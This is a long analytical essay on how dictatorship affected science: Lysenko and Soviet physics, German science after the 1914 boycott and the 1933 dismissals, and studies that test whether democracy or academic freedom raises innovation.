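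Claims that Lysenko caused famines need more caution. About six million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, when he was still a rising agronomist without control over research. Collectivisation, grain seizures and crop failures explain it far better than his method of chilling seed. The famine helped make his career because it made officials desperate for quick remedies. By the famine of 1946–47, which killed about two million, he ran agricultural science and bears some blame for its condition, but nobody has separated his part in those deaths from the effects of war, drought and the state's grain policy. The waste he caused is easier to show. Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare from a branching variety, when ordinary yields were 700 to 800 and earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed.

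Soviet biology undoubtedly fell behind, though nobody has convincingly measured by how much. Soviet geneticists were among the world's leaders in the 1920s. In 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA, Soviet universities were teaching that genes did not exist. Stalin had allowed a botanical journal to print criticism of Lysenko in 1952, but after Stalin's death Nikita Khrushchev also came to believe Lysenko's promises.

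Physicists helped bring genetics back. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. The signers included Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, both future Nobel laureates, and the nuclear weapons designers Yuli Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich. Lysenko lost the presidency of his academy, and in 1956–57 physics institutes opened genetics laboratories. But Lysenko still advised Khrushchev, and he returned as president in 1961 for another year. Genetics returned fully to teaching and research only after the party removed Khrushchev in October 1964.

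Even after Lysenko's fall, his followers kept their posts and trained new students. The man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. Lysenko fell 29 years after vernalisation failed. Very few false theories have survived so long after failing in practice, and that delay is the strongest evidence in the Soviet record that dictatorship slows error correction.

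Lysenko also had admirers in countries where he had no power. In Japan, biologists seriously discussed his ideas until the mid-1950s, partly because of anti-American feeling after the war. But his supporters there could not close their opponents' laboratories, and Lysenkoism became a fringe interest. Open institutions greatly reduced the harm from believing a false theory, though they did not prevent people from believing it.

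### The physics conference that never met

Relativity and quantum mechanics also seemed to conflict with the official philosophy. Marxist materialism holds that the world exists independently of anyone's mind, and both theories seem to give the observer a role. In relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time. In Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg's reading of quantum mechanics, a particle may have no definite position until somebody measures it. The charge against such ideas came from Lenin, who in a 1909 book had accused physicists who doubted objective reality of "physical idealism".

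*Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union* (Pechenkin, 2025) describes the main accusers. The philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov declared in a newspaper in 1948 that Bohr's philosophy belonged in the rubbish, and he disliked relativity even more. His ally Arkady Timiryazev, a physicist, had told a national conference of physicists in 1934 about American experiments that supposedly refuted Einstein. Both sides included physicists and philosophers, all of whom claimed to be good Marxists.

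Much of the hostility came from a quarrel over posts and privileges. Physicists at the Academy of Sciences mostly accepted the new theories and held the best positions. Professors at Moscow University complained that the academicians monopolised journals and resources, and in 1944 they refused to elect Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics, which he had held before the war. The professors saw from Lysenko's victory what an ideological attack could achieve.

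In late 1948 the ministry of higher education proposed a national conference on the lack of criticism of idealism in physics. Sergei Vavilov, a physicist, president of the Academy of Sciences and brother of the late geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, also signed the request and inserted a clause that gave the Academy a part in the conference. The party approved the dates of 21–26 March 1949, and according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, the organisers invited 600 physicists. The conference never took place, but the organisers' committee met some forty times, and speakers at the meetings denounced prominent colleagues for idealism and excessive respect towards the West.

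The popular explanation is that the atomic bomb saved physics. In the usual story, Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who supervised the bomb project, asked its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, about getting rid of these idealistic theories. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on them, Beria told Stalin, and the conference was cancelled. The evidence for this conversation is weak. Kowalski, who passed on one version to a physics mailing list, got it from someone who had heard it from a colleague of Kurchatov's, and the colleague was describing a private exchange from many years earlier.

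No known document gives the reason. Pechenkin found none, and a review in the political journal International Socialism reports that the archives the historian Ethan Pollock studied contain no explicit reason either, although the reviewer has little doubt that it was the bomb. Vizgin (1999) makes the fullest case for that view in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, arguing that physicists saved their science from the fate of biology by deliberately using their importance to the weapons programme. The American magazine Time had reported soon after the Lysenko session that Soviet physicists had until then escaped criticism because the state needed them for the bomb.

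A less dramatic explanation is that officials may have concluded that the meeting would cause trouble and settle nothing. The committee could not agree on how to run the conference or what it should achieve, and the party had approved only a neutral title about the state of physics and the teaching of physicists. The defenders of modern physics already held the leading posts in the Academy, unlike the geneticists, whose main institutes Lysenko controlled.

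The bomb probably explains why Soviet leaders would not let an attack on physics go as far as the attack on genetics. It is less certain that the bomb explains why the physics conference was cancelled, or that the conference would have destroyed the field. Chemists did hold a comparable conference in June 1951, on the theory of resonance, which describes a molecule as a blend of several simpler structures. Critics called the theory idealist. Its supporters lost part-time jobs and for a while could not publish in leading journals, but quantum chemistry survived.

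Physicists kept their equations but had to be careful how they interpreted them. Dmitry Blokhintsev had followed Heisenberg's interpretation of quantum mechanics in his popular textbook, but in the 1949 edition he rejected it and treated the theory as a description of large collections of particles. This is a respectable scientific position, but he later defended it with quotations from Lenin and Stalin. When the physicist Vladimir Fock disagreed, Blokhintsev accused him of leaning towards idealism.

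By 1952 the balance of power had shifted toward the physicists. When Maksimov attacked Einstein again, in a naval newspaper, leading nuclear physicists wrote secretly to Beria. The main philosophical journal printed Maksimov's views alongside a long reply by Fock against ignorant criticism of physics. Maksimov published almost nothing of importance afterwards. The physicists were right and Lysenko was wrong, but both had won by appealing to a powerful man.

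### Bombs, rockets and prisons

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The bomb closely followed an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given to Soviet intelligence. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without the spies, Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later. Espionage could not supply uranium, reactors or people able to judge whether the stolen information was correct. In 1951 the Soviet team tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design, and in 1953 it tested a hydrogen weapon based on an idea of Andrei Sakharov's.

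Soviet engineers launched the first artificial satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. Sergei Korolev led both efforts. The police had arrested him in 1938, the year they shot two heads of the rocket institute where he worked, and sent him to a labour camp in the far east. They later transferred him to a prison design bureau in Moscow under Andrei Tupolev, the country's most famous aircraft designer and a fellow prisoner. Engineers in these bureaus, which inmates called *sharashki*, had better food than in the camps and a strong reason to keep their places. Tupolev's group designed a successful wartime bomber at the Moscow bureau.

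The prison bureaus show that a state can force excellent technical work out of people who already know how to do it. But Tupolev and Korolev had learned their professions before their arrests, and Korolev achieved his greatest successes after his release. The bureaus also recovered only some of the talent that the police had taken from ordinary laboratories, since many other engineers had died.

Pure physics lost people in the same way. In 1937 and 1938 the state shot Lev Shubnikov, a pioneer of low-temperature physics, and Matvei Bronstein, who had done early work on the quantum theory of gravity. Landau spent a year in prison until Pyotr Kapitsa, the head of his institute, vouched for him. The authorities watched him for decades afterwards. In Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), a secret police report of December 1957 describes the theoretical physics seminar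 he ran and informers' accounts of his hostile remarks about the country's leaders. The state evidently considered him disloyal but too useful to remove.

Mathematicians needed little equipment, and anyone with the training could check their proofs. Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern foundations in 1933, and Moscow remained one of the world's great centres of mathematics. Mathematicians also came under political pressure. In 1936 a press campaign accused Nikolai Luzin, the founder of the Moscow school, of publishing his best work abroad. He remained in the Academy, but Soviet mathematicians afterwards published much less in foreign journals, which made their results harder for others to find.

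### Why physics survived and genetics did not

A ruler's need protects a science only if he knows that the science is necessary to meet it. The Soviet state needed grain at least as urgently as it needed bombs, but Stalin did not believe that he needed genetics to improve harvests, and the need for grain gave Lysenko his chance. The simplest explanation for why physics fared better than genetics, that the state needed physics, is therefore incomplete.

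A clearer difference between the two cases is how hard failure was to hide. A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, and foreign governments can detect the explosion. No physicist could have kept Stalin's support for long by promising a bomb that ignored quantum theory. But Lysenko could blame a poor harvest on the weather, the farmers or sabotage, and promise a new breakthrough for the following year.

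A field's distance from official doctrine only partly explains how it fared. Distance probably helped mathematicians, who could prove theorems without reference to Marxism. But physics fared better than genetics, even though Lenin had written a book about the philosophy of physics and nothing comparable about heredity. Stalin shared Lysenko's belief that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquire, and that belief mattered because Stalin held it. Mathematics also ran into trouble when it was applied to economics. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich devised a method for making the best use of scarce machines and materials, which should have been ideal for a planned economy. Orthodox economists objected to the values it assigned to resources, and his main book on the subject appeared only in 1959.

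Patrons mattered in every case, but they did not consistently favour good science. Stalin, the most powerful patron in the country, backed Lysenko. In 1950 he also intervened in linguistics, but on the side of the traditional scholars. Their opponents, followers of Nikolai Marr, had tried to replace the standard comparison of related languages with a revolutionary and anti-Western doctrine. Kojevnikov uses this dispute to argue against treating Lysenko as typical. The party claimed major successes in philosophy, biology, linguistics, physiology and political economy, but the results had little in common.

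| Field | Objection from doctrine | How an error would show | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Stalin believed that organisms inherit acquired traits | Slowly, in harvests that also depend on weather | Ban in 1948, full return after 1964 |
| Nuclear physics | Critics called relativity and quantum theory idealist | At the first weapons test | Public attacks, but research continued |
| Quantum chemistry | Critics called resonance theory idealist | Through experiments, though the dispute was mostly about interpretation | Some supporters lost part-time posts, but research continued |
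| Linguistics | Marr's school claimed to be the Marxist one | No practical test | Stalin silenced Marr's school in 1950 |

Soviet linguistics recovered because Stalin happened to choose the better theory. If he had chosen the worse one, as he did in biology, linguists would have had no independent body to appeal to. Open systems also make mistakes, but they do not usually make a whole discipline depend on one person's judgement.

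Soviet genetics and physics show that scientists can do excellent research under a tyranny when the ruler needs the result and cannot fake it. A field without that protection may still survive, as quantum chemistry did, but a ruler's favourite with a false theory can destroy it. We cannot tell from two sciences exactly how much each cause contributed, particularly since the bomb gave physicists a clear test, a use and a patron together.

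### Inventions without products

The American historian Loren Graham argued in *What Have We Learned About Science and Technology from the Russian Experience?* (1998) that money matters more to the survival of science than political freedom does. Soviet physicists did some of their best work under Stalin's terror, while Russian science shrank in the 1990s, when researchers were free but the state had stopped paying them properly. This is evidence against the claim that science cannot succeed without political freedom, but not against the claim that freedom helps it.

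In *Lonely Ideas* (2013), Graham turned to how the Soviet Union used its scientific results, where its record was much worse. Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov shared the 1964 Nobel Prize in Physics with the American Charles Townes for work that led to the laser, but the companies that made fortunes from lasers grew up elsewhere. Soviet engineers built original computers in the early 1950s, but at the end of the 1960s the government decided to copy machines from the American firm IBM.

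Graham argues that an invention needs a society that will adopt it. A Soviet inventor could not found a company or look for a private investor, and a factory manager who stopped production to try a new process risked missing his targets. The state could overcome these obstacles when it was the customer, as it was for missiles and spacecraft, but not for the thousands of civilian products that no minister had thought to request.

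Communism alone does not explain the problem, since Graham found the same pattern before 1917 and after 1991. Pavel Yablochkov's electric lamps lit streets in Paris in 1878, but he could not build a lasting business in Russia. Graham blamed weak legal protection for inventors, distrust of private business and officials who saw independent wealth as a threat. These obstacles could persist under an elected government, and a dictatorship could remove some of them without letting its scientists criticise it.

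## German science after 1914 and 1933

Soviet scientists lost colleagues, foreign contacts and the freedom to disagree at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from their history which loss did the most damage. These losses are easier to separate in German history. The First World War and the boycott that followed cut German scientists off from many of the leading researchers abroad, but most professors kept their posts. In 1933 and 1934, the Nazi government expelled about one in seven of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities, while the rest went on working. Each event affected some fields or departments severely and others very little, so economists have treated both as natural experiments.

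### Cut off from foreign research

Before 1914, scientists in Germany had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and researchers elsewhere depended on their journals. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, 14 of them Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto defending their army's actions in Belgium, where it had killed civilians and burned the university library at Leuven. In retaliation, Allied scientists founded an International Research Council after the war that excluded Germany and its wartime allies, and they kept German scientists out of many international conferences until 1926. Scientists from Britain, France, the United States and other Allied countries organised this themselves, without orders from a dictator, and Germany was also a democracy for most of that time.

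Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how much contact scientists lost. They used the dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on every journal issue when it arrived. Before the war, a leading German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 27 days during the war, up from ten. Scientists also held only seven large international congresses between 1915 and 1918, compared with 443 between 1900 and 1914.

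In scientific papers, the share of references that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share that went to research from the author's own country. Iaria and colleagues describe this as a decline of about 85 per cent, but that figure combines a fall in references to enemy research with a rise in references to research at home, so the number of references to enemy research fell by less than 85 per cent.

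Most scientists who didn't cite the enemy's newer papers probably didn't know about them. If they had read the papers and refused to cite them out of spite, they should also have stopped citing what the enemy had published before the war, but they kept citing it.

To find out whether this ignorance did any harm, the researchers compared scientists who lived through the same war but had depended on foreign research to different degrees. A comparison of output before and after 1914 would have included the many other ways war disrupts research. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany, and 32 per cent of the leading research they cited before the war came from what became the enemy camp, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. If contact with foreign scientists matters, the biochemists should have suffered more, even though both groups had the same government and the same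 draft.

Iaria and colleagues ran this comparison across fields and countries for 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. Their estimates imply that after 1914 the number of papers each scientist published per year fell by about a third in a field like American biochemistry, relative to a field like American biology. For Italian physicists, who had depended on enemy research more than almost anyone, the estimated fall was 55 per cent relative to a field that cited leading research only from home. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 per cent.

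The effect on technology was harder to trace because American patents did not formally cite scientific papers until 1947. The researchers listed words that first appeared in the titles of papers between 1905 and 1930, such as "isotope" and "superconductor", and searched for them in 2.5 million American patents. "Magnetron", the name of a device later used in radar and microwave ovens, appeared more than 9,500 times. For each paper, they counted how often its new words appeared in patents granted 15 to 30 years later. Scientists in a field like American biochemistry again did worse than those in a field like American biology, by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scientists normally differ from one another). This effect is small, but it suggests that the loss of contact affected technology decades later.

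The results held when the researchers left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for differences in war deaths between countries. The effect of the boycott itself is less certain. Scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also lost output, about half as much as those who had relied on enemy research, and in the main comparison the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The war may therefore have done some of its damage by making all foreign contact harder, and the boycott may have added less than its organisers hoped. The scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930, although journals had been arriving nearly on time for several years.

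German physicists nevertheless did some of their greatest work during the boycott. Werner Heisenberg published the first version of modern quantum mechanics in 1925, when about half of all international conferences still excluded Germans. Physicists in Germany had unusually strong colleagues at home and kept some foreign contacts. Niels Bohr, from neutral Denmark, lectured at Göttingen in 1922, and Heisenberg later worked with him in Copenhagen. A country with a large scientific community and a few good contacts abroad can apparently withstand a good deal of isolation. But elections and a free press could not make up for the American biochemists' loss of German journals.

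### The dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, less than ten weeks after Hitler became chancellor, his government passed a law that removed people of Jewish descent and political opponents from the civil service, which included university professors. The law at first exempted people who had held their posts since 1914 or had fought at the front in the First World War, but some of them resigned in protest, including the Nobel laureates James Franck and Fritz Haber. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost about 13 per cent of their chemists, 14 per cent of their physicists and 18 per cent of their mathematicians.

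The losses were very uneven. Göttingen, which had perhaps the best mathematics department in the world, lost more than half of its mathematicians, while many other departments lost nobody. The government dismissed people for their ancestry and politics, not because their departments were already in decline. So if the departments that lost people did worse afterwards than those that lost nobody, the dismissals are the most likely reason.

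The dismissals clearly damaged the careers of many mathematics doctoral students whom the government did not intend to persecute. The effect of teachers on their students is normally hard to measure, because good students choose good universities, which also tend to have better laboratories. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) avoided this problem by studying mathematics students whose departments lost professors in the dismissals. He estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors made a student 13 percentage points more likely to publish the dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become a full professor later.

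Professors who stayed were much less affected. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and compared those who lost colleagues in their own department with those who did not. He found no sign that losing colleagues, even outstanding ones, made these scientists less productive. This is surprising because universities spend heavily to bring eminent scientists together, believing that they improve one another's work.

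Losing a collaborator apparently affected scientists differently from losing a local colleague. An earlier version, also called *Peer effects in science*, reported that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 12.5 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. The summary of the published article does not repeat this finding, so it deserves less confidence. It would still make sense, because an established professor already has collaborators and correspondents elsewhere, while a student depends on whoever teaches at the local university.

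The effects on whole departments were large and lasted for decades. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the later loss of university buildings and equipment to Allied bombing in Germany and Austria. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists initially reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

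A department can decline like this even if every remaining professor works as well as before. It loses the papers that the expelled scientists would have written, and it may fail to find equally good replacements. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more damage than losing others because stars attract other successful scientists. A star could easily draw good people to one department while also discouraging rivals elsewhere from working on the same subject, which would fit the finding by Azoulay and colleagues that outsiders did more work in a subfield after its star had died.

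The comparison with bombing needs some caution. After the war, German governments rebuilt the universities, but few of the expelled scientists came back. Buildings recovered and departments did not partly because money could replace the buildings. Research in the 1930s also needed less expensive equipment than much research does now. A bomb that hit a modern particle accelerator would stop much more work than one that hit a mathematics department in 1944.

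None of these studies measures what dictatorship did to the scientists who stayed. Waldinger compared departments that lost people with departments that did not, all of them under Nazi rule. If fear and propaganda had reduced every German physicist's output by a fifth, output would have fallen by the same proportion in both groups, and the comparison would show almost none of the loss. The studies show that losing teachers and star scientists did harm, but they would have given much the same results if an elected government had dismissed the same people.

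### German physics and the scientists who stayed

In Nazi Germany, two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led a campaign to impose on science a doctrine they called "German physics". They claimed that a scientist's race shaped his science, and they rejected relativity and much of quantum theory as Jewish inventions remote from experiment. Both men had supported Hitler since the early 1920s. Stark became head of the national institute for physical measurement in 1933 and of the main research funding agency in 1934.

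In July 1937 the weekly newspaper of the SS called Heisenberg a "white Jew", meaning a non-Jew who thought like a Jew. Heisenberg appealed directly to the SS leader, Heinrich Himmler, as their mothers knew each other. After an investigation of about a year, Himmler cleared him and forbade further attacks. Even so, the movement was strong enough to deny Heisenberg the chair of theoretical physics in Munich, which went in 1939 to Wilhelm Müller, an engineer who rejected modern theoretical physics.

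This was the movement's last important success. At a meeting in Munich in November 1940, its representatives had to accept relativity and quantum mechanics as established parts of physics. In 1942 Carl Ramsauer, an industrial physicist who led the German Physical Society, complained to the education ministry that the attacks were helping American physics overtake German physics. That same year, Heisenberg took charge of the country's leading physics institute.

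Lenard and Stark had only a few dozen active supporters and no theory that could replace quantum mechanics. Stark had quarrelled with so many officials that he lost control of the funding agency in 1936. The physicists he attacked had allies in industry and aircraft research, whose work the armed forces needed. Hitler never made the movement's ideas official doctrine. If he had, these disadvantages might not have mattered, since Lysenko's theory was no better and lasted for decades with Stalin's support. Heisenberg was safe because Himmler had decided in his favour, much as leading Soviet physicists later depended on Beria.

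The scientists who remained could still do excellent work. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission when they found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Chemists at the company IG Farben, looking for insecticides, discovered the nerve agents tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938, and the Allies did not learn of them until late in the war. Army engineers under Wernher von Braun had generous funds and a customer who wanted exactly what they were building, and in October 1942 they successfully launched the V-2, a rocket far ahead of any other country's.

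Like Soviet physics, these successes count against the claim that scientists need democracy to do first-rate work. But they are only weak evidence that Nazi rule did German science no harm, because Hahn had trained before the First World War and most of the leading chemists had qualified before 1933. The results for doctoral students suggest that the next generation would have been weaker if the regime had lasted.

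The discovery of fission also depended on a physicist whom the regime had driven out. Lise Meitner had worked with Hahn for about thirty years and had helped start the uranium experiments, but she fled Germany in July 1938 because of her Jewish descent. Hahn wrote to her in Sweden about the barium, which he could not explain. She and her nephew Otto Frisch, another refugee, worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two.

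### How much of the talent survived elsewhere

Many of the expelled scientists continued their work abroad, so other countries gained some of the research that Germany lost. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) estimated what the United States gained in chemistry. They compared American patents in the narrow technical fields of German chemists who had moved to the United States with those in the fields of German chemists who had not. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

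The émigrés seem to have achieved this mainly by attracting new people to their fields. Inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive. This fits Waldinger's findings in Germany, where established professors carried on much as before while students and departments suffered. Eminent scientists apparently mattered most to people who had not yet chosen a subject or a place to work.

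The 31 per cent is probably not all a gain for the world, or even for the United States. Some of the Americans who entered the émigrés' fields would otherwise have invented something else, much like the outsiders who moved into a star scientist's subfield after the star died. If some of them left the fields used for comparison, the estimate counts each such move twice, as a gain in one group and a loss in the other. Patent counts also leave out most of what mathematicians and theoretical physicists contributed.

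Other talent was lost entirely. The mathematician Felix Hausdorff, one of the founders of topology, killed himself in 1942 to avoid deportation. The Nazis removed another mathematician, Fritz Noether, from his post in Breslau. He found a new one in the Soviet Union, where the police arrested him in 1937 and shot him in 1941. Many younger people whose names no study records never finished their training. Nobody has compared the total of these losses with the gains abroad, so it is unknown how much of the damage to German science was a transfer to other countries. The share was probably large in chemistry and nuclear physics, because British and American universities and laboratories could employ the refugees.

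Other countries gained much less from the breakdown of 1914. Few scientists moved, and fields on both sides lost access to useful research. The United States did benefit from licensing confiscated German patents to American firms, which economists have found increased American invention in the 1930s. But the patents described existing inventions, and licensing them could not replace the research that scientists would have done if they had known of each other's results.

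Losing scientists to a rival can be worse for a government than losing them altogether. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist who could not safely return home, were working in Birmingham. As foreigners from an enemy country, they could not take part in secret work on radar, so they were free to think about uranium. They calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235 instead of tons, and their memorandum helped persuade the British government to start a weapons programme. Both later worked at Los Alamos. Hitler's government had expelled people who might have worked for it, and they could help its enemies only because other countries took them in.

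## A century of data on political regimes and research

Waldinger compared departments within Germany, so he could not measure how much dictatorship itself harmed research. That requires comparing countries with different governments. Economists and political scientists have made such comparisons to test the Popper hypothesis, that democracies innovate more than autocracies. They give each country yearly scores for its politics and its research, then estimate how the two are related. Some find that freedom benefits research greatly, and others find no benefit.

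### The gap between countries and the effect of change

Democracies innovate more than autocracies on average. An analysis on the LSE's business blog found materially lower innovation scores in non-democratic countries. There were exceptions, as China and Vietnam scored well above that pattern, while India and Indonesia, both democracies, scored poorly. But the gap could exist even if democracy did not help research. Rich countries can afford laboratories and are mostly democracies. Some also had good schools and reliable courts long before every adult could vote.

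Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017), in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, tried to remove these lasting differences. They studied 156 countries between 1964 and 2010 using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in countries that became democratic with the change over the same years in countries that did not. Suppose established democracies file 100 patents a year per million people and autocracies file 10. One autocracy then introduces free elections, and ten years later it files 15. If the countries that remained autocracies also went from 10 to 15, the estimated effect of democracy is zero, even though established democracies still file far more patents than either group.

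Gao and colleagues accept that democracies innovate more, but they found no direct positive effect of democracy on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality. However, their estimates rely mainly on countries that changed regime, and a new democracy inherits its professors and laboratories from the old regime. If the main benefit comes through better schooling, it may take a generation to appear.

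Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that democracy increased innovation in data on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017. Their statistical model, a form of the generalised method of moments, accounts for how much a country was already innovating, since a country that filed many patents last year will probably file many this year. It also uses older values of the variables to help separate cause from effect. However, they counted trademark applications as well as patents. A company can register a trademark for a new brand of biscuits, so trademarks are better evidence of commerce than of research.

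Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Democracy's limited impact on innovation*, studied 61 developing countries between 2013 and 2020 and found no statistically significant effect of democracy on innovation. They measured innovation with the output half of the Global Innovation Index, which combines measures of new knowledge with measures of creative goods and online creativity. This was sensible because the other half includes a score for a country's institutions, which is part of what the study was testing. But few countries change regime in eight years, and any benefit from better schooling would barely have begun to show, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a slow one.

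### Academic freedom and patents

The largest estimate in favour of freedom comes from a study of academic freedom rather than democracy. Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Academic freedom and innovation*, combined patent records from 157 countries between 1900 and 2015 with V-Dem's Academic Freedom Index. More than 2,000 experts, most of them academics, had scored countries on five aspects of academic freedom:

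- freedom to research and teach
- freedom to exchange and publish findings
- the autonomy of universities
- the absence of surveillance and intimidation on campus
- scholars' freedom to criticise the government

An increase of one standard deviation in a country's academic freedom was associated with 41 per cent more patent applications two years later. Five years later, patents also received 29 per cent more citations, after allowing for the number of patents. One standard deviation is a large change, about a third of the range of possible scores. India's score fell by slightly more than that between 2011 and 2021.

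The researchers adjusted for permanent differences between countries and for worldwide trends, so a rich country's lasting advantages do not explain the 41 per cent, though changes in wealth might. When they also adjusted for income per head, population and migration, the estimate fell to 32 per cent, but some of this drop may arise because they had these figures for only about three fifths of the original observations. It is also unclear how far to adjust for income. If academic freedom makes a country richer and the country then spends more on research, the adjustment removes part of the benefit the researchers are trying to measure.

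The timing of the effect gives more reason for doubt. Research takes years to produce an invention, so a gain in academic freedom should have little effect on patents at first and more later. But the estimate is 40 per cent for patents filed in the same year, 41 per cent after two years and 39 per cent after four. Academic freedom usually changes slowly, so a real effect could still produce this pattern. But the data cannot show whether freedom causes patents or some other slow change, such as the growth of modern industry, causes both.

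To deal with this problem, Audretsch and colleagues used instrumental variables, which change the suspected cause but can affect the outcome only through that cause. One was how democratic a country had been five years earlier. Their estimates ranged from 37 to 61 per cent, depending on the instrument. But democracy is a valid instrument only if it affects innovation through academic freedom alone, and it could also affect it through courts, newspapers or business law. The researchers acknowledge that some evidence suggests a direct link between democracy and innovation.

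An earlier version of the study, *Academic Freedom and Innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), includes a check that shows how badly this assumption can fail. The check replaced the experts' scores with a record of whether a country's constitution protected academic freedom. With the ordinary method, constitutional protection was associated with 68 per cent more patents. With earlier democracy as the instrument, the estimate implied that protection multiplied patents by about eighteen. A constitutional clause could not plausibly have so large an effect, so the estimate probably included the effects of everything else that distinguishes democracies from autocracies.

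The earlier version also grouped countries by the total number of patents they had filed. One standard deviation more academic freedom was associated with more than twice as many patents among the top 25 countries, but about 6 per cent fewer outside the top 75. This may help explain why Ahmed and colleagues found no relationship in developing countries, since free universities may do little for patenting where few firms can use their results. But grouping countries this way exaggerates the contrast. South Korea is in the top group partly because its patenting grew enormously, and its academic freedom increased over the same decades. A country that gained as much freedom but few patents would be left out of the top group, where it would have lowered the average.

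In *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024) used 1,278 yearly observations from 121 countries to compare two routes by which democracy might affect innovation. The first was through market institutions such as secure property rights, stable money and light regulation, and the second was through people's freedom to find information and express ideas. They found that democracy worked mainly through the second route. The two need separate measures because a country can have market-friendly institutions and still restrict information, as Singapore does through censorship despite having one of the world's most market-friendly economies.

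Their result fits Polanyi's view that researchers need to see one another's work, and the damage Iaria and colleagues found when scientists lost access to foreign journals. It could also explain some conflicting results, since a new democracy that frees its markets but keeps its censors would gain little. However, countries with freer information may also have better schools or more internet access, which could increase innovation even without democracy.

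Democracy and academic freedom are hard to separate, since either of V-Dem's scores for 2022 predicts about four fifths of the variation in the other. The choice of which one to study therefore probably explains only part of the disagreement between Gao's group and Audretsch's. The world wars don't explain it either, because the academic freedom estimate is still about 36 per cent when the data start in 1980. A more likely reason is that Gao and colleagues looked for a difference after countries became democratic, while Audretsch and colleagues looked for a relationship between gradual changes in two series that both rose over much of the twentieth century.

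Audretsch and colleagues calculated from their estimates that the worldwide decline in academic freedom over the previous decade had reduced the number of patents by at least 4 per cent. That figure is only as reliable as the claim that academic freedom leads to more patents. Their data end before the recent decline in US academic freedom, which began in 2020 and intensified in 2025, according to the Academic Freedom Index (2026).

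### Patents, papers and discoveries

Patents are a poor measure of science. They record inventions that somebody wants to own, so they leave out most of mathematics, much of basic physics and nearly all of the social sciences. Papers cover these subjects better, but governments can increase the number of papers by paying for them. The number of major discoveries is much harder to inflate, but there are few of them, and prize committees may take decades to recognise one, by which time the country may have a different government.

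*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries*, an abstract for a research seminar, describes a new dataset of universities, scientists and major discoveries around the world from 1900 to the present. Countries with better political institutions had larger academic sectors and produced more research, including more discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. They also produced more frontier research for a given number of academics. A government could make up for a small academic workforce by hiring, but that would not make each academic more productive.

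The study also follows countries through sharp improvements or deteriorations in their institutions. If a long-term trend were responsible for the difference in research, the difference should be visible before the political change. The abstract reports that institutional changes drove the results, not long-run trends. This is better evidence than a comparison of averages, but political upheavals often bring war or economic collapse too, as in Russia after 1991. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether the advantage per researcher is small or large.

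In *Autocrats and the Academy*, Wig, Dahlum and Gjerløw studied 13,000 universities and more than 20 million publications from 1950 to 2020. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which compares each affected country with a weighted average of other countries whose output had followed a similar path. They found that autocracy significantly reduced a country's total scientific output, though their conference abstract does not include the size of the reduction.

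*Democracy, Complexity, and Science* (Whetsell, Dimand and colleagues, 2021), which covered 124 countries between 2007 and 2017, also found that democracy helped scientific performance. The strength of the relationship depended on how complex a country's economy was and how closely the country was connected to the rest of the world. Foreign partners may therefore offset some of the effect a government has on science at home.

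| Study | Countries and years | Measure of research | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 156 countries, 1964–2010 | Patents, their citations and originality | Difference-in-differences | No direct positive effect of democracy |
| Wang and colleagues | 132 countries, 1980–2017 | Patents and trademarks | Generalised method of moments | Positive effect of democracy |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 61 developing countries, 2013–2020 | Index of innovation output | Several panel methods | No significant effect of democracy |
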